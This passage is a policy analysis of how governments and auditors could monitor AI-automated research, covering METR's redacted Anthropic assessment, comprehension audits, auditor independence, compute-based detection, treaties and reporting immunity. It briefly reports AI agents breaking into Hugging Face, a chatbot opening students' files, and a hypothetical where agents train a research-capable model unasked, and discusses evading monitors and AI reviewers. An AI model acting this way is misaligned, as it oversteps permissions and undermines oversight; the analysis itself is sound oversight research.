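Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of how quickly algorithms were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can examine the trend in test scores but have to rely on METR's explanation of why it changed.

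Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, estimated what a doubling implies. In Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If only software progress speeds up, efficiency has to grow about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. AI would then have to multiply researchers' labour by the square of two to three, or about four to nine. Cotra's estimate for today is about ten, because good ideas get harder to find.

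Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, but people judge their own productivity poorly. Anthropic's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would be a better check on Cotra's first step, and the details of bottlenecks would help check the second.

Anthropic also narrowed the work partway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. A bank could not cancel part of an examination in this way.

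### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed what Anthropic tells the public about automated research. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the same report expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said a speed-up above two was plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

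METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, found more basic faults. In its February report, Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

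These reviews are good evidence that a voluntary monitor can find and publish errors. METR and other outside testers have also found weaknesses in companies' own systems for monitoring AI agents. But under a voluntary system, monitors can examine only the companies that agree to it, and only on the subjects those companies choose to open. Google DeepMind's public statements about its own acceleration partly conflict, and nothing obliged the company to let METR review it on similar terms.

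### Testing whether people understand the work

METR measured how fast the research was going. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes checking whether the people in charge of the research still understand it, using something like a thesis defence for AI researchers.

Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training method, and study its code and records without telling the team. They would then call the people responsible to a meeting, giving them too little notice to cram. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

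The researchers would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves, and why they made the main decisions. They would only need to be quite familiar with the results. Nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field generally knows. Different people could answer different questions, as long as someone could answer each important one.

| Grade | Reason | Consequence |
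|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team shows adequate understanding of everything the auditors examine | None, though auditors may suggest improvements |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a less important part | The team must close the gap by a deadline, and auditors check again |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding in an important part | The company pauses development and any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until auditors verify a remedy |

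A team that did not hold its meeting in time would face the same restrictions as a team that failed, until it held the meeting. After repeated failures, a department would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw releases it had already made. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal.

A comprehension audit would probably expose an employee who approved AI's proposals within seconds, because the employee would have to explain the work.

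Auditors could examine only a sample. If a team doesn't understand a fraction *f* of its work, and auditors pick *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one such piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With *f* at 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With *f* at 5%, 17 audits give only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90.

The audits are therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single dangerous piece of work. If a company produced 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and nobody understood 50 of them, 17 random audits would on average examine fewer than one of the 50. Auditors could improve the odds by focusing on important work or on work that people had barely reviewed.

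The evidence for the proposal is mostly about the problem, not the remedy. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the volume of code had risen while human reviewers were making fewer comments per line. Reviewers may be overwhelmed, but the code may also have improved, or software may now catch the simpler mistakes. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI's help understood it less well and were worse at finding faults, but were not significantly faster on average. A 1996 study supports part of the remedy, finding that people who felt accountable for a decision checked an automated system's advice more carefully.

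Understanding the research does not make it safe. A team could pass a monitor's check by explaining every detail of a method that leads to a dangerously capable model. It could also pass even if its model had unintended goals that the team couldn't explain.

### A compulsory programme and six voluntary promises

S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme for AI developers. They would have to give the Department of Energy, on request, materials that could include their code, training data and model weights. The department would run standardised and classified tests, including attempts to defeat a system's safeguards, and advise Congress on the risk of losing control of AI.

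A fine of $1 million a day would hardly deter a large developer, so the bill's ban on releasing a system without complying would probably matter more. But to release a system, a developer only has to take part, not pass. A developer with an alarming result could apparently release its model anyway unless Congress or another agency acted. It could also keep using the model internally.

The White House is using a voluntary agreement. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements an accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before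 they have a common standard to apply.

Anthropic has already chosen several evaluators. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

| | Who pays | Who appoints | What the monitor may see | Power to publish | Power to halt work |
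|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied free AI use | Anthropic invited METR | Extensive internal data, within limits Anthropic set | Yes, after Anthropic's redactions | None |
| External comprehension audits | Not settled | A regulator could, if a law required the audits | Code, records and staff | Full report to management and overseers; a redacted version could be public | A failing grade triggers a pause, which managers enforce |
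| S. 2938 | The government | The government | Code, data and weights on request | Reports to Congress | Can block release if a developer refuses to take part |
| Auditors under the accord | The company | The company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | None in the accord |

Khanna's proposed auditors would also work inside companies, but they would report to a federal agency.

Monitors also differ in the standard they apply. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the audits Illinois made compulsory in July measure companies against their own promises. A developer that promised little could pass easily. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices were good enough. That judgment would be more useful, but auditors would need far more expertise to make it.

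### The shortage of auditors

Few people have that expertise, and many of them already work for the companies. "The AI universe is a very small one," Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law calls for a profession that does not exist. A Massachusetts bill would need even more auditors, because it would require a yearly compliance check of each company and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months.

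The staffing needed to assess automated research alone looks manageable. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it three times a year at six developers would take about 500 person-weeks, or roughly ten full-time staff. A complete evaluation would need many more people, since it would also cover dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until enough outside organisations existed.

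Auditors can also use AI to read what they don't have time to read themselves, but they then depend on that AI. When METR investigated the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts to review, some of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on AI, at a cost of roughly $400,000. They repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise their processing limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. They also could not be sure that the AI was describing the other agents' behaviour accurately.

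Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Recruiting more people would not supply those methods. Without the kind of detailed standards that financial auditors use, AI auditors often have to decide for themselves what counts as evidence. This is a reason to start with things auditors can verify now, such as how a company divides its computing power or whether staff understand a new training method.

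### Auditors who depend on the companies

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would generally be considered conflicted.

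Job prospects can also influence evaluators. During the Anthropic assessment, a member of METR's team who had been discussing a role at the company received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, might not catch such a case. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting, and the standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

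A monitor may also soften a report because it wants to be invited back. METR criticised Anthropic's redactions even though it acknowledged that doing so could affect its future access, and its two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were unflattering. That record counts in METR's favour, but it is less reassuring about evaluators that earn money from the company, such as Accenture, which has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially, but a firm can meet both criteria and still want to please a commercial partner.

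There is good evidence that changing who appoints and pays auditors can make them more honest. The Indian state of Gujarat required some factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment with 473 of these factories, published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half for a new system. They assigned auditors to those factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things together, so the result does not show which mattered most.

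Congress could copy this by charging frontier developers a compulsory fee and letting a public body assign the auditors. It could also restrict job moves, as it does in banking, where a senior examiner generally has to wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. But a waiting period would worsen the shortage of auditors, because some people would turn down a job that kept them out of the industry afterwards.

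Monitors appointed by the government could still be captured, meaning that they come to share the interests of those they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had been too deferential to banks. Rotating monitors between companies and having a second team repeat part of their work would help.

### Secrets in both directions

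Companies worry that a monitor will leak what it sees. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses.

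Monitors can reduce this risk by limiting who sees sensitive information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to small groups. A company could also require monitors to read its most valuable files on its premises, so that no copies leave the building.

Protecting secrets while still persuading the public is harder. Redactions were much lighter in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR noted individually. One likely reason is that a rival gains little from learning that another company's agents misbehave, but could gain a great deal from learning which methods sped up research. Secrecy may therefore be a bigger problem for monitoring automated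 research than for most other safety work.

The government could review the evidence without disclosing it to rivals or the public. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A law could instead require developers to give officials an unredacted copy of every assessment and let the regulator decide what to withhold from publication. Developers would then have to justify each redaction to someone with no commercial interest in it.

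### Monitors who can warn but not stop

According to Cotra, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. Anthropic said in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models.

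METR may have influenced that decision, though the timing alone does not prove it. But METR had no power to make the company declare that it had crossed the threshold, or to slow the research afterwards.

One reply is that a monitor does not need to give orders if the law attaches consequences to its findings. An accounting firm cannot shut down a company whose books are unreliable, but it can refuse to approve the accounts, and a company listed on an American stock exchange needs an auditor's opinion to meet its legal duties to investors. Congress could similarly require an independent opinion before a developer starts a large training run or lets a new model lead research. The same law would have to control who appoints the auditor, because the requirement would achieve little if the developer could dismiss a critical auditor and look for a friendlier one.

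## Detecting violations at home and abroad

A rule on automated AI research works only if someone can find out when a company breaks it. A reporting duty depends on detection as much as a ban does, because a company that hands a line of research to AI agents can leave it out of its reports.

### What automated research leaves behind

AI agents doing research use chips and electricity, and they produce code, experiment records and eventually a better model. Outsiders can see only some of these traces.

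| Trace | What it can show | Who can see it without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and buildings | Roughly how many chips a site can run | Utilities, and anyone with satellite images |
| Chip purchases and rentals | How much computing power a company has | Chipmakers, cloud providers and readers of financial filings |
| Records of computing jobs | How many chips each job used, and for how long | The cloud provider, if the company rents its chips |
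| Code and experiment logs | What the agents tried, and who or what chose it | Usually nobody |
| Staff | Which skills the company is hiring or losing | Anyone, in part, from job adverts and public profiles |
| The finished model | What it can do | Anyone who can use it, but only after release |

The logs are the best evidence of whether people or AI systems are directing the research, and the hardest for outsiders to get. Sometimes nobody keeps the relevant records. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026), a professional AI auditor, describes auditing a university whose chatbot had begun opening students' personal files. The engineers had fixed the fault without recording it, and August finds that most organisations have no record of such events. A law that relied on logs would first have to require companies to keep them.

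Public information gives a fair idea of how much computing power a company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for five frontier developers from their electricity disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. It estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes, and used the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100 chips. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million, which is too wide for an outsider to tell if the company had moved 100,000 chips from serving customers to running research agents.

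Monitoring only the leading developers would also miss most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the top five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Large training runs and small experiments

A large training run is hard to hide because it uses thousands of chips for weeks. Someone has to sell or rent out those chips, and a utility has to supply the power.

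But these runs account for only a small part of research computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Training those models accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The figures measure money rather than operations and have wide margins of error, but the share was a minority at all three companies.

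OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research share, they used about 5% of the company's computing, and other research used 45%. Anthropic put a larger share into research, spending about $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. A regulator that looked only for large training runs would miss most of the work that AI agents could take over.

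Important discoveries can come from small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 technical advances behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been made with eight H100 chips or fewer. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips.

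Eight H100 chips draw about as much electricity as eight American homes and, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, could perform 10^21 operations in under four days. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes computing power on this scale as "small enough to be effectively undetectable". The study was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence.

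Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything that closed companies kept secret. The computing power used to develop each advance has also been growing about 2.5 times a year. If the trend continues, the typical advance in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is much easier to find. Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a large run to confirm its results, and a regulator who missed the discovery might still catch the company using it.

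### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a regulator develops a test that looks for forbidden research in computing records. It flags 90% of forbidden projects and wrongly flags 5% of lawful ones, and one project in 100 is forbidden. These numbers are invented, but they would be respectable for a new test. Among 10,000 projects:

| | Forbidden | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
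| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All projects | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test classifies 95% of the projects correctly, yet 495 of the 585 it flags, or 85%, are lawful. Lawful projects are so much more common than unlawful ones that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags.

If the regulator only asks each flagged team for more information, 495 innocent teams have to do some paperwork, and the regulator has 585 projects to examine instead of 10,000. If prosecutors treated a flag as evidence of guilt, they would investigate more than five innocent teams for every guilty one. Judges issue criminal search warrants only for probable cause, and a flag that is usually wrong would probably not be enough by itself.

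Regulators can often inspect with less evidence than prosecutors need for a search. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant if a business refused them entry, but could get one by showing they had chosen the business under a neutral general plan. A regulator might therefore be able to inspect a laboratory that a prosecutor could not yet search.

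The regulator could also reduce the share of false alarms by testing only frontier developers' projects. If one in five of those projects was forbidden, about 82% of the flagged projects would be forbidden. Running a second, independent test with the same error rates on the 585 projects originally flagged would leave 81 forbidden projects and about 25 lawful ones. But the two tests together would miss 19 of the 100 forbidden projects, and real tests are rarely independent. For example, a safety project whose computing records resemble those of forbidden research may well have similar code too.

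### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support compliance with limits on AI research, from search warrants to lie detectors, and judges whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most likely to expose a secret project. A good precedent is the 1989 defection to Britain of Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme. He revealed that the programme was far larger than Western governments had realised.

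The chance that someone will report a forbidden project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 500 employees has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. With five employees, it is about 5%. Automation reduces the number of employees a project needs, so it weakens whistleblowing as well as deterrence.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would add federal protection. Neither offers rewards like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A prison sentence raises no money, so a criminal law would need another way to fund rewards.

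Inspectors work better at companies the government already knows about. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors at an AI laboratory would have far more to read, so Scher suggests having AI screen all code and experiment records and report only possible violations, which would also protect trade secrets. But the inspectors would have to make sure the company submitted all its code and nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

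Better tools for detecting violations are some way off. The Institute for Progress reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how others use their chips. It thinks a government may be able to enforce rules at home without such technology, since it can threaten legal action against companies within its borders. An agreement between rival countries would need stronger checks.

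### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Suppose a company asks its AI agents to make training cheaper. Over a weekend, the agents find a better method and, without being asked, use it to train a model that can do AI research on its own. A monitoring system flags the work on Sunday, but no employee reads the alert until Wednesday.

To convict anyone under a law like S. 5493, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model had the forbidden ability. Test scores vary with the tools and time the model is given, so the defence could call experts who had run the same test and got a different result. Sanders and Casar also include easily modifiable systems in the ban on superintelligence. Proof would be harder still for these systems, because the prosecutor might have to prove what a modification would have done if someone had made it.

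The prosecutor would also have to connect the model to a person or a company, because an AI agent cannot itself be a defendant. Courts can hold a company responsible for what its employees do, but they have not settled whether the same applies to what an AI agent does.

The defendant's mental state would be the hardest thing to prove. An unread alert does not show that anyone knew about the model. It might support a charge of recklessness if managers knew that staff read only a tiny fraction of alerts and still let the agents train models unsupervised. From Wednesday onwards the case would be much simpler, because a named employee would have read the alert and investigators could see what that person did next.

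Most of the evidence would come from the company's own records. Companies have no right against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employee has to hand over company records even if they might incriminate him personally. There could be far too many records for people to read, as METR found when it investigated OpenAI's agents. If prosecutors relied on AI to analyse them, the defence would ask how often it made mistakes. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges can consider a method's error rate when deciding whether a jury should hear an expert's conclusions.

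A regulator enforcing a reporting rule would have less to prove. If a company had to report every model that AI agents trained without human approval, the regulator would need to show only that such a model existed and that the company had not reported it.

### Whether a national ban would move the research

Opponents of a ban argue that it would move dangerous research abroad instead of stopping it. They say Chinese developers are close behind and would not have to obey an American law. American researchers and investors might also leave for countries that allowed the work. August likewise writes that "no company or country can afford to stop first", and therefore recommends registration, incident reports and audits, none of which would require a company to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that the industry's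 competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

The claim that China is close behind is well supported. The Institute for Progress puts the gap at about eight months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for MIRI, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause.

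But catching up with American developers is easier than overtaking them. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. They have also rented American chips. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. If American developers stopped improving their models, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy.

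The United States can also make it harder for China to catch up. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimates that, in the best case, tighter controls on chips and distillation could extend the American lead to more than two years. A lead that long would make a temporary pause much less risky, but it would not last long enough for a permanent ban.

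A whole company would struggle to move abroad because it would need new data centres, and the US government controls exports of the best chips. Congress can also restrict what Americans do in other countries. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese plants make advanced chips, and several equipment suppliers withdrew American staff after the rule appeared. Small teams are harder to stop. A few researchers could leave with a copy of a model and rent chips in a third country, and they would not need many colleagues if the model could do most of the research.

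A reporting law gives companies less reason to leave, since they can comply and continue their research. It could still put American developers at a disadvantage if their reports leaked to foreign rivals.

### National law as a step towards agreement

Supporters of a ban reply that a country has to limit its own companies before it can credibly ask other countries to limit theirs. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says S. 5493 would direct the United States to do both.

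This reply has some historical support. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays that contained chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nine years later it joined other countries in the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals worldwide. The national ban showed that industry could manage without one major use of the chemicals, though it did not cause the treaty by itself.

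Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded the programme that Pasechnik later exposed. Like biological weapons research, AI research is hard to detect because a small team can do it in ordinary buildings. A national ban could therefore help bring about a treaty but would not ensure that other countries obeyed it.

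### Appeals from governments and campaigners

National leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) in September, and the Finnish president's office published it on September 21. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories. They included Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but neither the United States nor China.

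The leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible international institution to set standards and "enable verification". They did not mention recursive self-improvement. Evaluators could check compliance with the testing requirement by examining each model before release, but they could miss a model that a company used only for its own research.

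Campaigners wanted a more specific limit. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' appeals but thought the situation urgent enough to need practical solutions. On September 24, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which more than 20 organisations signed, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it could be done safely. Because companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, the signatories wanted a common threshold that outsiders would verify. Auditors would choose what to test and could publish their findings.

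Verifying a common threshold would require every developer to measure automation the same way and give auditors access to research logs to check the results. Anthropic's index, which the company grades itself, could not serve this purpose in its current form.

Four days later, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, went further in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), calling on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had also urged. Brakel wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China. One such device would measure a data centre's power use to infer whether its chips were training models or serving customers, without revealing the company's data. It could help enforce a limit on large training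 runs, but it could not show whether a person or an AI system had chosen an experiment.

### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to discuss AI risks but have not announced any limit on automated research. The United States announced a bilateral dialogue in September 2026. The Institute for Progress recommended using it to develop shared guidelines on automated research and discuss which verification technologies each side would accept.

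Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

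Inspectors cannot verify a promise of human control until the governments define it. If it means that a person must approve the development of each new model, each country would need to see the other's laboratory records of who approved each one. Both would probably consider those records secret. The Institute for Progress describes a possible solution in which an AI system trusted by both sides would read the records, report only whether a violation had occurred, and then erase its memory. Nobody has yet made this reliable enough for a treaty.

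### A draft treaty that restricts research

The MIRI draft is much more specific. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 5493. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Countries would also outlaw research that could advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions would remain, possibly for decades, until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

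To verify the limit on training, governments would have to find most of the world's existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so anyone trying to break the limit in secret much faster than that would need many more chips.

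Better algorithms would undermine this safeguard, as they would any computing threshold. After four years of the threefold annual gains that Scher and colleagues cite, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 22 days. The Institute for Progress thinks efficiency may now be rising at least tenfold a year, which would have a similar effect in two years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as computing power.

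The restriction on research would be much harder to verify. About half of the advances in Barnett's study would have been possible with eight H100s, half the number the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Governments would therefore rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find forbidden research. This would be easier while only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the necessary skills. Inspectors would also examine permitted training runs, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research elsewhere.

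Countries may hesitate to use the inspection powers they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no country has ever done so. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines only whether chip tracking, inspections and export controls are technically feasible for agreements of this kind, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems could determine whether a government lets foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

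Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and propose starting with measures that build trust and transparency. But waiting makes secret projects harder to detect. Today such a project needs both chips and skilled researchers, and either could reveal it. Once a model can do the research by itself, the project needs only chips and a copy of the model.

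## Combining disclosure and monitoring with criminal penalties

A government depends more on companies' own reports when secret research is harder to detect. But if the research is a crime, the people who would have to report it have a strong reason not to.

A longer prison sentence for forbidden research would not persuade managers to report it. Suppose a manager discovers that a project has become forbidden research, which carries 20 years in prison. The manager puts the chance of conviction at 50% after reporting it and 10% after staying silent, so the expected prison time is ten years for reporting and two for silence. Doubling the sentence would double both figures, and silence would still be the better choice. Congress could add a separate penalty for concealment, but it would have to exceed 80 years to make reporting more attractive. If the research itself were legal, the manager would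 risk no prison time by reporting it, and even a short sentence for concealment would make reporting the better choice.

These invented figures illustrate where the two approaches conflict. A government can punish people for hiding research or ignoring an order to stop and still expect honest reports. If it punishes the research itself, it can expect few honest reports from the people doing it unless it offers them some protection.

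### Limited immunity for pilots

Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not received the warning.

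The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The FAA can't use a report against the person who filed it, and if it discovers the violation in some other way, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided that:

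- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified
- the FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person reported it within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year. It uses them to warn of hazards such as confusing charts and faulty equipment. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better aircraft, training and collision warnings also contributed, and it is hard to tell how much the reports helped.

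Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection increases reporting. A 2001 law required pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, protected most who did so from punishment, and made it an offence to leak their reports. Danish controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and in the first year under the law they filed more than 900. The law changed several things at once, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer. But the authorities learned about hundreds of incidents they would otherwise have missed.

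Congress could not copy the American aviation reporting rules for AI unchanged, because they exclude crimes. NASA passes reports of criminal offences to the Justice Department, so if automating AI research were a crime, a similar system would not protect anyone who reported it. Developers may also gain a great deal from letting AI run their research, whereas a pilot gains nothing by flying at the wrong altitude. Immunity should therefore cover conduct before the report, and end if the company continues it.

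Prosecutors already offer immunity for disclosing one serious crime, price-fixing. In 1993 the Justice Department promised not to prosecute the first company in a cartel to confess before an investigation began, or its employees if they cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. But cartel members feel pressure to confess because another member might do so first, and a developer hiding its own research has no such partner. Congress could create some of that pressure by offering immunity to the first employee who reports a forbidden project.

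### When a report is a confession

The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. Federal law required bookmakers to register with the tax authorities and pay a special tax, but nearly every state banned gambling, and the authorities made the register available to prosecutors. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court overturned James Marchetti's conviction for failing to register and pay, because registering would have amounted to admitting a crime. The tax remained valid, but the government could not punish people for failing to comply if they invoked the privilege against self-incrimination.

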